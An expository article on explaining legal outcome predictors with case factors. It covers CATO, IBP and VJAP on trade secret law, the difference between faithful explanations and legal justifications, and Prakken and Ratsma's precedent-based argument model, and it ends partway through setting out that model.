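# Explaining legal outcome predictors with case factors, and whether factors can justify a decision

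## Outcome predictors, factors and two meanings of explanation

An outcome predictor is a program that takes a description of a legal case and predicts how the case will end, such as which side will win or whether a court will find that a state violated someone's rights. Most such programs learn from large collections of past cases and give no legal reason for their results. Researchers in AI and law, a field that has built computer models of legal argument since the 1980s, have tried to supply these reasons. Their main tool is the factor, a recurring pattern of fact that favours one side but does not decide the case alone. They combine factors with precedents, the earlier decisions in which the same factors appeared. How well this works depends on the question being asked. A litigant or judge may ask how the program arrived at its prediction or whether the predicted decision would be legally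 right, and a good answer to one question can be useless for the other.

### What predictors take in and how well they do

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor for ordinary American lawsuits, built from 102,721 cases filed between 1996 and 2022. It makes a new forecast at every document in the court file. A language model first answers a fixed list of questions about the document (the area of law, the parties, the relief sought, pending motions). The system also turns the text into numerical vectors, which it uses to find the resolved cases whose records look most like the pending one, and adds the track records of the judge and the law firms. Together these give 98 features per document, which a set of decision trees converts into probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement.

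On the most recent fifth of the cases, which were not used in training, the program's top prediction among the three outcomes was correct for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". When the program gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95 to 97% of the time, but it gave probabilities that high for only about one document in twenty. More information helped little with the other documents. A simpler version that used little beyond the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case was right for 58%, and the full version did no better in the hardest cases.

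The most influential features record how often plaintiffs won in the most similar earlier cases. Lera and colleagues compare this to a lawyer's reasoning by analogy. The comparison is limited because the program measures how similar two texts are and counts who won, but does not identify which shared facts gave the earlier court a reason for its decision.

Researchers also often test outcome predictors on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4, among the strongest models at the time, the facts of 22 recent cases on freedom of expression. Its predictions matched the court's rulings in 77 to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt. Answering "violation" every time would have scored 77%, so the model's best result was only one case better.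 Older papers report much higher scores, often above 90%, but Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, found that only 12 of 171 papers had used information that existed before the judgment. Feng, Li and Ng (2026), in a position paper also called *Legal Judgment Prediction*, complain that researchers still mostly pursue better scores on standard datasets. There has been some change, as *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) predicts a case's next proceeding instead of its final outcome.

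The "true" outcome is also less certain than these percentages suggest. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that nobody knows how a court would have decided a case that settled, and that a judgment nobody appealed might have been overturned on appeal. They tested this on fair-trial cases from the human rights court, where a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases and a Grand Chamber of seventeen makes the final ruling in a few. A text model trained in the usual way, which treats Chamber rulings as correct, did no better than chance on 34 Grand Chamber cases. Training only on Grand Chamber cases helped somewhat, though the scores varied a lot between training sets and 34 cases is a small test. A "correct" prediction therefore matches what a particular court decided at a particular stage, whether or not that decision was right in law.

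A bare number is enough for some users. An insurer or a litigation funder bets on many cases at once and needs good odds only across the whole portfolio. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026), plaintiffs' law firms use AI to pick out the cases most likely to bring a large jury award. A litigant usually has only one case. If she learns only that she will probably lose, she does not know whether the problem is a gap in her evidence, which she could still fill, or a rule of law that no evidence can overcome. Medvedeva and McBride think that reasons grounded in law are essential for people without a lawyer, and merely desirable for lawyers, who can work out their own.

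A bare prediction is even less useful to judges. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken explain why with an example. Suppose that 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If we know only that a man is called Giovanni, 80% is a sensible estimate of the chance that he is Italian, but the figure no longer applies once we learn that his surname is Dutch. Similarly, a judge always has the whole case file, so the predictor's success rate over all cases does not carry over to the case she is deciding. She must usually also give reasons for her decision. Bex and Prakken conclude that if a predictor can help a judge at all, it will be through its explanation, and only where that explanation addresses the legal merits.

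### Factors, issues and precedents in trade secret law

Most of the work on such explanations concerns one area of American law, the misappropriation of trade secrets. A business can sue on this ground if it believes a rival took its recipe, customer list or manufacturing process. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley chose this area for HYPO, the program that started the line of research. Vincent Aleven used it too for CATO, a successor that taught law students to argue from precedents. CATO's version of the law largely follows the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law on civil wrongs.

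CATO has 26 factors, thirteen for each side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists each with a number and a letter for the side it favours, p for the plaintiff or d for the defendant. F6p, for example, means that the plaintiff took security measures, and F10d means that the plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders. When the conditions of a legal rule hold, its conclusion ordinarily follows, whereas a factor is only weighed with the others. The Alabama court that decided *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* in 1987 reasoned this way about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The defendants argued that others could easily duplicate the recipe. The court answered that this could not defeat the claim by itself and had to be weighed along with the evidence of secrecy, and Mason won.

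The absence of a factor generally counts for neither side. If the defendant bribed nobody, the plaintiff has one fewer argument, but that is no reason to find for the defendant. The one exception in CATO is security, where taking no measures is itself a factor, F19d. A case may still contain neither F6p nor F19d, because the plaintiff took some precautions but not enough for F6p to apply.

Security measures can be lax or strict, and a plaintiff may have told two outsiders or two hundred. An aspect of a case that takes a range of values like this, each more or less favourable to a side, is called a dimension. A factor either applies to a case or does not, so factors are easier to handle than dimensions, but they do not record differences of degree, such as how many outsiders the plaintiff told.

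An issue is a legal question that the court must answer to reach the outcome. The two main issues in trade secret law are whether the information was a trade secret and whether the defendant misappropriated it. Information is a trade secret if it was valuable and its owner made an adequate effort to keep it secret. Misappropriation can happen through a breach of confidence or through improper means such as bribery. Each factor bears on particular issues. For instance, bribing an employee (F2p) bears strongly on whether the defendant used improper means, but not on whether the information was valuable.

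Once someone has determined which factors the facts of a decided case support, a factor-based program stores only those factors and the name of the winner. The stored precedents form the case base, and the new case whose predicted outcome needs explaining is the focus case. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) use the predictor's training data as the case base, so that the explanation draws on the same past decisions the predictor was trained on.

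They illustrate their method with two precedents and a focus case, to which Bench-Capon later gave names. All three cases are invented.

| Case | Outcome | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Plaintiff won | F6p security measures; F26p deception | F10d disclosure to outsiders; F24d information obtainable elsewhere |
| NoMeasures | Defendant won | F2p bribery of an employee | F10d disclosure to outsiders; F24d information obtainable elsewhere |
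| Bribed | To be explained: a win for the plaintiff | F2p bribery of an employee; F6p security measures | F10d disclosure to outsiders; F16d product reverse-engineerable |

(The name NoMeasures is a little misleading. The case lacks F6p, but it does not contain F19d either.)

Bribed shares two factors with each precedent, but the precedents had opposite outcomes. The plaintiff will want to rely on Deceived, where the owner of the secret had also taken security measures and talked to outsiders. But the plaintiff in Deceived could show deception, which the plaintiff in Bribed cannot. Competitors can also learn how the product in Bribed works by taking it apart, a problem the plaintiff in Deceived did not have. The defendant will prefer NoMeasures, another bribery case, but faces similar difficulties, because the plaintiff in Bribed did protect the information and nobody could get it elsewhere.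 Neither precedent settles the case, so an explanation of why the plaintiff wins has to say why Deceived still applies despite the differences, and why the court should not follow NoMeasures.

### What an explanation may be

Suppose a predictor predicts that the plaintiff will win Bribed, and someone asks why. One answer describes how the program reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can convince people even when the prediction is wrong. A justification, by contrast, is a set of reasons that would make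 the decision legally right, whatever process produced it.

In one experiment on judges, all three differ. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with a language model. Some judges read about a defendant who deeply regretted the violence, and others about one who had mocked the tribunal. Half of the judges received a precedent under which the prosecution need not prove that the general's aid was "specifically directed" at the crimes, so the conviction should stand. The other half received a precedent that favored overturning the conviction. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, yet the judges ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant, and they gave the precedents less weight than the law required.

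A predictor trained on decisions like these might forecast that the remorseful general will win, although the precedent is against him. "He showed regret" would be a faithful explanation of that forecast, but no court could use it as a ground for reversal. "The prosecution never proved that his aid was directed at the crimes" sounds like a legal reason and might well convince a reader who had not seen the precedent. However, it would not explain the forecast, and it is not a valid reason because the precedent removes that requirement. The materials instead justify upholding the conviction. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o, by now an old model, followed precedent in this appeal and ignored sympathy. That is better legal reasoning, but it would presumably have made the model worse at predicting how those 31 judges decided.

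Plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking readers what they think of an explanation measures only its plausibility, since a reader who could see whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as deleting the words listed as decisive in the explanation and checking whether the prediction changes. They do not expect any explanation to be completely faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to giving a yes-or-no answer.

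Assessing a justification requires people who know the law. Raina and colleagues had three law students grade GPT-5.4's written reasoning against the court's own. Step-by-step instructions from a legal expert raised the average grade for comprehensiveness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, while the share of correct predictions fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. The students saw only the model's finished text, so they could not judge whether it described how the model reached its answer.

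Explanations built from factors mostly aim at justification, as Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge of their own method. It uses only the predictor's inputs and outputs, and shows how a different, more readable model could justify the same result, though the predictor may have reached it differently. That may be enough for a judge who wants arguments to check, but it does not help a litigant who suspects that the program counted her nationality against her.

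Prakken and Ratsma also judge their explanations by three features that they take from Tim Miller's survey of research on how people explain things to each other, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). A good explanation is selective, presenting only the points that matter most to the outcome, so an explanation of Bribed need not cover all 26 factors. It is also contrastive, which means that it explains why this outcome occurred rather than the other one, so for Bribed it must address NoMeasures as well as cite Deceived. Finally, it is social, which means that what it should contain depends on what the listener already knows and believes. The owner of the business probably needs to be told why a reverse-engineerable product weakens the claim, which a trade secrets lawyer would already know.

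## CATO and IBP: arguing and predicting with factors

Kevin Ashley's group at the University of Pittsburgh developed CATO in the 1990s and IBP (issue-based prediction) in 2003. CATO uses the factors of a case to write arguments for either side, but does not decide who should win. IBP uses the same factors and precedents to predict a winner, and prints the steps that led to the prediction. Modern outcome predictors rarely show such steps, so IBP is a useful standard for later explanations, although its accuracy depends on a lot of human work.

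### From HYPO's dimensions to CATO's factors

HYPO, CATO's predecessor, argued both sides of a trade secret case. *Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988) describes it as a program for adversarial reasoning with real and hypothetical cases, and classifies the counterexamples that one side can bring against the other's precedents. HYPO compared cases along dimensions, such as the number of disclosures the plaintiff had made, so it could treat a plaintiff who told six outsiders as having a stronger case than one who told sixty.

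CATO replaced dimensions with factors, which do not capture these differences of degree. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013) explain in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* that CATO also added a factor hierarchy, which places the factors under more abstract ones. The hierarchy records what each factor is relevant to, and CATO needs this information to determine whether a difference between two cases matters.

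The table below gives all 26 factors, grouped by the issues they bear on. The grouping comes from Grabmair (2016), in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, a Pittsburgh dissertation that reimplemented IBP and built a successor to it. Some factors bear on more than one issue. (The numbers run to 27 because F9 fell out of use.)

| Issue | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
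|---|---|---|
| Was the information valuable? | F8p access to it saved the defendant time or expense; F15p only the plaintiff made the product | F11d it concerned customers and suppliers; F16d product reverse-engineerable; F20d competitors knew it; F24d obtainable from public sources |
| Did the plaintiff keep it secret? | F4p the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement; F6p security measures; F12p outsiders who received it had to keep it confidential | F10d disclosure to outsiders; F19d no security measures; F27d disclosure in a public forum |
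| Did the defendant breach a confidence? | F4p (as above); F13p noncompetition agreement; F21p the defendant knew the information was confidential | F1d disclosure in negotiations with the defendant; F5d the nondisclosure agreement did not specify what was confidential; F23d the plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| Did the defendant use improper means? | F2p bribery of an employee; F7p the plaintiff's former employee brought product information along; F14p use of restricted materials; F22p invasive techniques; F26p deception | F3d the defendant's employee was the product's sole developer; F17d independent research; F25d the defendant reverse-engineered the product |
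| Did the defendant use the information? | F7p, F8p and F14p (as above); F18p identical products | F17d and F25d (as above) |

### Three steps of argument in the Mason case

*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the Lynchburg Lemonade case, is the usual example of how CATO generates arguments. Tony Mason, a bartender, mixed Jack Daniel's whiskey, Triple Sec, sweet and sour mix and 7-Up into a surprisingly popular drink. He and Winston Randle, a sales representative of the distillery, talked about using the drink in a promotion. About a year later the distillery was developing a national campaign for Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason said he had shared the recipe on the understanding that his band would appear in the promotion. He got nothing in return. The jury found for him but awarded him only one dollar.

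In CATO, three factors in the case favour Mason: he took security measures (F6p), nobody else made the drink (F15p), and the distillery knew the recipe was confidential (F21p). Two factors favour the distillery: Mason disclosed the recipe in negotiations (F1d), and others could work it out from the drink (F16d).

CATO's arguments have three steps. In the first, the plaintiff or defendant cites a precedent that the same side won, preferably the one that shares the most factors with the focus case, whichever side those factors favour. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, use *Bryce v. Gladstone* as the precedent for Mason. Bryce, a software company, presented its method for designing information systems to potential customers, who then wrote a manual that duplicated its procedures and forms. Bryce sued and won. The case shares three factors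 with *Mason*: security measures (F6p), the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential (F21p) and disclosure in negotiations (F1d). Mason can therefore argue that the first two outweighed the third in *Bryce* and should do so again.

The distillery replies in the second step. It could cite a counterexample, a precedent that a defendant won and that shares at least as many factors with *Mason* as *Bryce* does. Otherwise it can distinguish *Bryce* by pointing to any of three differences that leave Mason worse off than Bryce was. Bryce had a nondisclosure agreement (F4p), and the defendants' manual was identical to Bryce's product (F18p). Mason has neither advantage. Others could also reverse-engineer Mason's product (F16d), a problem Bryce did not face. The uniqueness of Mason's drink is another difference, but it helps him, so the distillery gains nothing by mentioning it.

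In the third step Mason answers the counterexample or downplays the distinctions. This step uses the factor hierarchy, in which each abstract factor has ordinary factors beneath it that are reasons for or against it. Two factors that favour the same side and share a parent can stand in for each other. Wyner and colleagues call this substitution, and they apply it to the missing nondisclosure agreement. F4p and F6p both show an effort to keep the information secret, so Mason's security measures can take the agreement's place. Two factors that favour opposite sides can cancel each other if they share a parent. The uniqueness of the drink (F15p) therefore cancels the fact that others could have copied it (F16d).

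The second answer is better than the first. Bryce had taken security measures as well as obtaining an agreement, so Mason is offering as a replacement something Bryce already had. None of the substitutions and cancellations that Wyner and colleagues list for the two cases answers F18p, so the distillery can still argue that Bryce won because the products were identical.

CATO's full hierarchy has several layers, and Bench-Capon explains that downplaying a difference is more persuasive when the common ancestor is close. CATO can also use the hierarchy to emphasise a difference. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) describes procedures for both, and says that CATO blocks an interpretation that other factors in the case strongly contradict. Without the hierarchy, any extra factor could offset any other, so bribery of an employee might "replace" a missing security measure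 even though the two are unrelated.

### A written argument arranged by issue

CATO organized the full arguments it wrote for students by issue. Each argument began with the conclusion and the issues that supported it, then covered the issues one by one. For each issue, CATO first gave the factors favoring the side it was arguing, then used precedents to explain why the opposing factors did not defeat that side's position.

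In *Mason*, such an argument begins with the claims that the recipe was a trade secret and that the distillery breached a confidence. Mason's security measures and the uniqueness of the drink support the first claim. Others could work out the recipe, but on this argument it can still be a trade secret. The support for the second claim starts with the distillery's knowledge that the recipe was confidential. The obvious objection is that Mason disclosed the recipe in negotiations. The reply cites *Bryce*, in which Bryce also disclosed its method while hoping for a sale.

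The Alabama court treated reverse engineering in much the same way. In the passage Bench-Capon quotes, the court says that courts have protected information that others could easily duplicate, and it cites *KFC v. Marion-Kay* and *Sperry Rand v. Rothlein*. Both cases are in the collection that Ashley's group later used for IBP. *KFC* is an ideal precedent on this point because Grabmair lists only two factors for it, F6p and F16d, and the plaintiff won. But the entry for *Sperry* does not contain F16d, so a program that searched the collection for reverse-engineerable products would miss a case that the judges thought relevant to that question.

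The court used *KFC* and *Sperry* for one point in the case, regardless of what else those disputes were about. Bench-Capon later based his objection to explanations that ignore issues on this practice.

CATO generated these arguments to teach beginning law students. Aleven and Ashley explain in *An Instructional Environment for Practicing Argumentation Skills* that an abstract representation of each case lets students concentrate on the argument and guides their reading of the text. In the version Aleven describes in *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, students worked on written arguments and could ask the program for examples, which it generated on the spot from the cases at hand.

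Aleven and Ashley evaluated CATO in a legal writing course in 1997. Students who used it improved their basic argument skills about as much as students taught in small groups by an experienced instructor, but the instructor's students did better on a more advanced writing task. AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* adds that looking up cases by factor was simpler for students than searching the full text. The results suggest that law teachers recognise CATO's moves and want students to master them, but do not show whether the side with the better CATO argument tends to win in court.

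### How IBP predicts

CATO only had to produce arguments for both sides. A program that predicts outcomes must also decide whose argument succeeds, for example whether Mason's security measures make up for the missing agreement. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley made this more manageable by having IBP decide the issues one at a time and then combine the results.

IBP's top level is a small set of strict rules taken from the Restatement of Torts, which they called a logical model. To win, the plaintiff must establish value, secrecy and misappropriation. Improper means are enough for misappropriation, but a breach of confidence counts only if the defendant also used the information. Below these rules are the five issues in the table. No rule resolves them, so IBP uses factors and precedents. Grabmair describes the procedure as follows.

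1. IBP lists the issues on which at least one factor of the focus case bears.
2. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, that side wins the issue.
3. If the factors on an issue conflict, IBP retrieves the precedents that contain all of them. It adopts the hypothesis that the side which won most of these precedents will win the issue. If that side won every one of them, the hypothesis stands.
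4. If some precedents went the other way, IBP tries to explain them away. It may disregard a contrary precedent when a "knockout factor" accounts for the result. Four defendant factors have this status: no security measures (F19d), information known to competitors (F20d), a waiver of confidentiality (F23d) and disclosure in a public forum (F27d). If any exception remains, IBP abstains on the issue.
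5. If no precedent contains all the factors, IBP broadens the search to less similar cases and tests the hypothesis on those. If it cannot broaden the search, it abstains.
6. IBP combines its answers on the separate issues according to the logical model.

An issue still needs an answer when the case has no factors that bear on it. Court opinions usually leave out what nobody disputed, so a missing factor often means that the defendant conceded the point. Grabmair understood IBP to decide such issues for the plaintiff, though the published descriptions were somewhat ambiguous.

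*Dynamics Research v. Analytic Sciences*, a 1980 Massachusetts case, illustrates the procedure. The plaintiff was the only maker of its product (F15p), had taken security measures (F6p) and had a nondisclosure agreement with the defendant (F4p). The agreement did not specify what was confidential (F5d), and the plaintiff had disclosed its information in a public forum (F27d).

Grabmair prints the original program's output for this case. On breach of confidence, IBP found only F4p, so the plaintiff won that issue. On secrecy, F4p and F6p favored the plaintiff and F27d favored the defendant. IBP retrieved four precedents with all three factors, and the defendant had won all four. On value, F15p conflicted with F27d, and the defendant had also won the only matching precedent, *National Rejectors*. Without both value and secrecy there was no trade secret, so IBP correctly predicted a win for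 the defendant.

The reasoning on secrecy is respectable legal argument. Four other plaintiffs had taken precautions, obtained an agreement and disclosed their information in public, and all four lost. One of these cases, *Jostens*, came two years after *Dynamics*, so the Massachusetts court could not have relied on it. The reasoning on value is much weaker. In *National Rejectors* the plaintiff had also disclosed the information to outsiders and had taken no security measures, so the court could have ruled against it on secrecy however valuable the information was. IBP's case base records who won each case but not who won each issue, so the program has to treat the overall outcome as evidence about the issue. Knockout factors reduce this problem when a precedent contradicts the hypothesis, but not when a precedent's outcome fits the hypothesis for an unrelated reason, as may be true of *National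 Rejectors*.

### How accurate IBP was

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 185 trade secret cases, predicting each one using all the others. IBP was right in 91% of them, which was better than the standard learning programs in the comparison and better than its own rules or precedents used separately. The runner-up was naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a win and combines the estimates as if the factors were independent.

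Grabmair could not reproduce the 91%; his reimplementation, with the original issue model, reached 85.4% on the same number of cases. He could not establish exactly which factors the original program had assigned to which issues. For example, IBP's surviving output for *Dynamics* counts disclosure in a public forum under both secrecy and value, but the diagram of IBP's model that Grabmair reproduces lists it only under value. When he substituted his own assignment of factors, including one that IBP had left out, accuracy fell to 79%.

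He then removed the cases in which every factor favoured the same side, since these are easy to predict and involve no weighing. IBP predicted 81% of the remaining 121 cases correctly. Without the knockout factors, IBP had to abstain when precedents conflicted, and it scored 58.7%, three cases worse than always answering "plaintiff". Much of IBP's success on contested cases therefore came from four factors that people had marked in advance as especially damaging. The marking makes legal sense, since a plaintiff who took no precautions usually has a poor claim, but IBP did not derive it from the precedents.

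There are two further reasons for caution about all these figures. First, Ashley's group selected the cases by hand to cover the range of issues and factors, so they are not a random sample of trade secret litigation. Second, experts coded the factors from the courts' written opinions. A judge who has decided for the defendant will tend to describe the facts that support that decision, so the coding may contain hints of the outcome. Medvedeva and McBride's criticism of predictors that rely on information from the judgment applies to IBP too.

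### SMILE: reading the factors from text

Before IBP can predict an outcome, someone has to read the case and assign its factors. In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley wrote that the cost of this work had slowed the development of case-based systems and limited their availability. Their program SMILE was meant to assign factors automatically. It used text classification, learning from passages that contained a factor to recognise the same factor in new text. Replacing the names of people, companies and products with their roles in the case helped, because a classifier that has learned how "the employee" behaved towards "the plaintiff" is more likely to recognise the factor in a new case than one that has learned about particular people.

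Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, connected SMILE to IBP so that a user could enter a description of the facts and receive a prediction with IBP's explanation. IBP predicted outcomes well when people supplied the factors, but SMILE was much weaker at finding them, and the combination had only some success.

IBP's procedure explains the loss. If SMILE misses the public disclosure in *Dynamics*, nothing remains against the plaintiff on secrecy or value, and IBP will predict that the plaintiff wins on both issues, with no sign that a fact is missing. A reader can check the output against the text, but that means doing the coding SMILE was supposed to do. Researchers have since turned to language models for this coding.

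### Grabmair's predictor: weighing values across issues

Grabmair's system, VJAP, keeps the factors and issues but adds the purposes of trade secret law. It represents four values, his term for interests that the law protects: the plaintiff's property, the plaintiff's confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use public information. Each factor affects one or more of them. For instance, security measures protect the plaintiff's interest in confidentiality, while disclosure in a public forum waives it. Each effect has a weight between 0 and 1, for 55 weights in all.

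VJAP builds a graph of arguments from these materials. The top claim is that the defendant misappropriated a trade secret, and the arguments below it concern the issues, the values at stake in them and the precedents. The weights determine how much confidence the lowest arguments receive, and the program passes this confidence upwards. If the top claim's confidence is more than 0.5, VJAP predicts a win for the plaintiff.

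It learns the weights by trial and error on decided cases. In each round it changes one weight at random and keeps the change if the predictions are at least as good as before. Occasionally it keeps a change that makes the predictions worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set of weights.

VJAP can let strength on one issue compensate for weakness on another, which IBP could do only crudely through its knockout factors. In *ILG Industries* the plaintiff had shown its information to outsiders, though under confidentiality restrictions. VJAP generated an argument that information about such a unique product was so valuable that a lower standard of secrecy should suffice, citing *Allen*, where the plaintiff had taken no security measures at all and still won. It also generated a reply for the defendant that the information had saved the defendant time or expense in *Allen* but not in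 *ILG*.

The next table gives the share of the 121 contested cases that each method predicted correctly. The first column of results is for predictions made with all the other cases available, and the second is for predictions made with about four fifths of them.

| Method | All other cases available | Four fifths available |
|---|---|---|
| Always "plaintiff" | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| IBP, as reimplemented | 81.0% | 72.5% |
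| IBP without knockout factors | 58.7% | 56.2% |
| Decision tree | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| VJAP, each issue weighed separately | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| VJAP, all arguments | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| VJAP, all arguments, earlier precedents only | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| VJAP's weights added up, no arguments | 80.2% | 80.5% |

VJAP did ten percentage points better when it could trade one issue off against another than when it weighed each separately. Grabmair takes this, together with the sharp drop in IBP's performance without knockout factors, as strong evidence that courts do not decide the requirements of a legal rule in isolation. The result counts against a strict reading of IBP's model, under which a plaintiff who fails on secrecy must lose, however valuable the information. It is less clear that courts lower the standard of secrecy for valuable information, because the factors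 may be too coarse to show why the court in *Allen* was satisfied.

In the last row, the program only added up the weights on each side and predicted a win for the side with the higher total. It used no issues or precedents, yet it did about as well as VJAP with all its arguments, which casts doubt on the idea that legal argument improves prediction. The best version of VJAP, which cited only precedents from earlier years, tied with naive Bayes in one test and did slightly worse in the other. Grabmair did no significance tests, because 121 hand-picked cases are too few, and he had used nine of them while developing the system. Grabmair (2017), in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, therefore claims only that VJAP is competitive with common learning methods on a limited dataset. The arguments reduced accuracy little or not at all, and their main benefit is that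 a lawyer can read them.

### Why these explanations are faithful

IBP's explanation is faithful because it records the program's own computation and is not inferred afterwards by a second program. In *Dynamics*, IBP reached its prediction in three steps, which its printed explanation lists. It retrieved four precedents on secrecy, found that the defendant had won them all, and applied the rule that a trade secret must be kept secret.

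The deletion test that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend gives the expected result. According to the explanation, the plaintiff in *Dynamics* lost on the issues of secrecy and value because of the public disclosure (F27d). If we remove F27d and rerun the procedure, no factor opposes the plaintiff on either issue, and the prediction changes to a win for the plaintiff. If we instead remove the vagueness of the nondisclosure agreement (F5d), which the output had not listed under any issue, nothing changes. The factors that remain without F27d also occur in a real case, *Eastern Marble*, which a Massachusetts court decided three years before *Dynamics*. The plaintiff there had a unique product, security measures and a vague nondisclosure agreement, had made no public disclosure, and won.

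CATO's arguments show what a lawyer could say for each side. CATO makes no prediction for them to explain, so they cannot be faithful or unfaithful in this sense.

Grabmair writes that VJAP's arguments "themselves become the predictors", and this is right in so far as the prediction comes from the graph of arguments. But the prediction also depends on the learned weights, and the written arguments do not show how close the decision was. In *Thomas v. Best Manufacturing*, the plaintiff had taken security measures and had a nondisclosure agreement, and the only factor for the defendant was that the agreement was vague. The plaintiff won in court, but VJAP predicted a loss because its confidence in the plaintiff's claim was 0.486, just under the threshold.

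A lawyer could read every argument in that graph without learning why the total came to 0.486 rather than 0.51. Some of the weights were also unstable. Grabmair trained the best version 121 times, leaving out a different case each time, and the weight for the protection that a noncompetition agreement gives to confidentiality came out almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The numbers are part of a faithful account of how VJAP reached its prediction, but a court could not give them as reasons for its decision.

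An explanation that is faithful to the program is also weak evidence of how the court reasoned. Grabmair did not compare VJAP's arguments with the judges' opinions, and he did not expect them to match very well. IBP's explanation of *Dynamics* accurately reports that the program relied on *National Rejectors* to decide whether the information was valuable. A judge who followed that reasoning would be relying on a case that the plaintiff may have lost for lack of security measures.

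## The Prakken and Ratsma model: explaining a prediction by a debate over precedents

Unlike IBP, many modern predictors have no readable reasoning steps, and their owners often keep how they work secret. In 2020 Henry Prakken proposed using precedents to argue for a predictor's output, much as CATO would have done, without examining the predictor's inner workings. He and Rosa Ratsma extended the proposal in 2022 in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*.

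Prakken and Ratsma's method needs the past cases on which the predictor was trained, the side that each factor favours, and the predictor's output for the focus case. CATO generated arguments for both sides and IBP predicted a winner, but this method starts with the predicted winner and searches for arguments to support it. It handles only two possible outcomes, so it would need changes to explain a predictor that also forecasts settlements. Prakken and Ratsma designed it with legal decisions in mind, but they think it could also explain decisions about loans or job applications.

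### When precedents force an outcome

The debate uses a theory of precedential constraint, which defines when past decisions force the outcome of a new case. The philosopher John Horty developed two versions of this theory, and Prakken and Ratsma use the simpler one, the result model. It represents what lawyers call a fortiori reasoning. If a plaintiff won with a weak case, a later plaintiff with a case at least as strong must win too.

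To state this exactly, let c be a precedent and f the focus case. W(c) is the set of factors in c that favour the side that won c, and L(c) is the set that favour the side that lost. W(f) and L(f) are the factors in the focus case that favour those same two sides. The precedent forces a win for its own winner in the focus case exactly when

W(c) ⊆ W(f) and L(f) ⊆ L(c),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, the focus case has every factor that helped the earlier winner, and it has no opposing factor that the earlier winner did not also face.

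Deceived therefore forces a plaintiff win in any case that has at least security measures (F6p) and deception (F26p), and no defendant factors other than disclosure to outsiders (F10d) and availability elsewhere (F24d). NoMeasures forces a defendant win in any case that has at least F10d and F24d, and no plaintiff factor other than bribery (F2p). Bribed meets neither condition, so a court could decide it either way without contradicting these precedents.

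Precedents can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a court finds for the defendant even though the plaintiff's case is stronger than an earlier one that a plaintiff won. A case base like this is inconsistent, and it can require a new case to be decided for both the plaintiff and the defendant.

Horty's other version, the reason model, also takes account of the court's stated reason, meaning those of the winner's factors that the court thought sufficient to outweigh all the loser's factors. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) uses the same two precedents and supposes that the court in Deceived relied on deception alone. Deception then outweighs F10d and F24d together, so a deceived plaintiff with those two weaknesses must win even without security measures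 (F6p). The result model leaves that case open because F6p is missing. If the reason contains all the winner's factors, the two models agree. Prakken and Ratsma set the reason model aside. It would make no difference in Bribed, because neither precedent would force an outcome, whichever factors the two courts relied on.

### Relevant differences

When a precedent does not force the outcome, the relevant differences between the two cases are what stand in the way. Prakken and Ratsma write the set of these differences as D(c, f). In the notation above,

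D(c, f) = (W(c) \ W(f)) ∪ (L(f) \ L(c)),

where \ means "without" and ∪ joins two sets. The first part contains the factors that helped the earlier winner and are missing from the focus case. The second contains the opposing factors that are new in the focus case. (Prakken and Ratsma use two formulas, depending on whether the precedent's outcome matches the prediction, but both reduce to this one. A later restatement by Peters, Bex and Prakken, in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026), needs only one.)

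For the two precedents this gives

- D(Deceived, Bribed) = {F26p, F16d}: the plaintiff in Bribed was not deceived, and competitors can reverse-engineer the product.
- D(NoMeasures, Bribed) = {F6p, F24d}: the plaintiff in Bribed took security measures, and nobody could get the information elsewhere.

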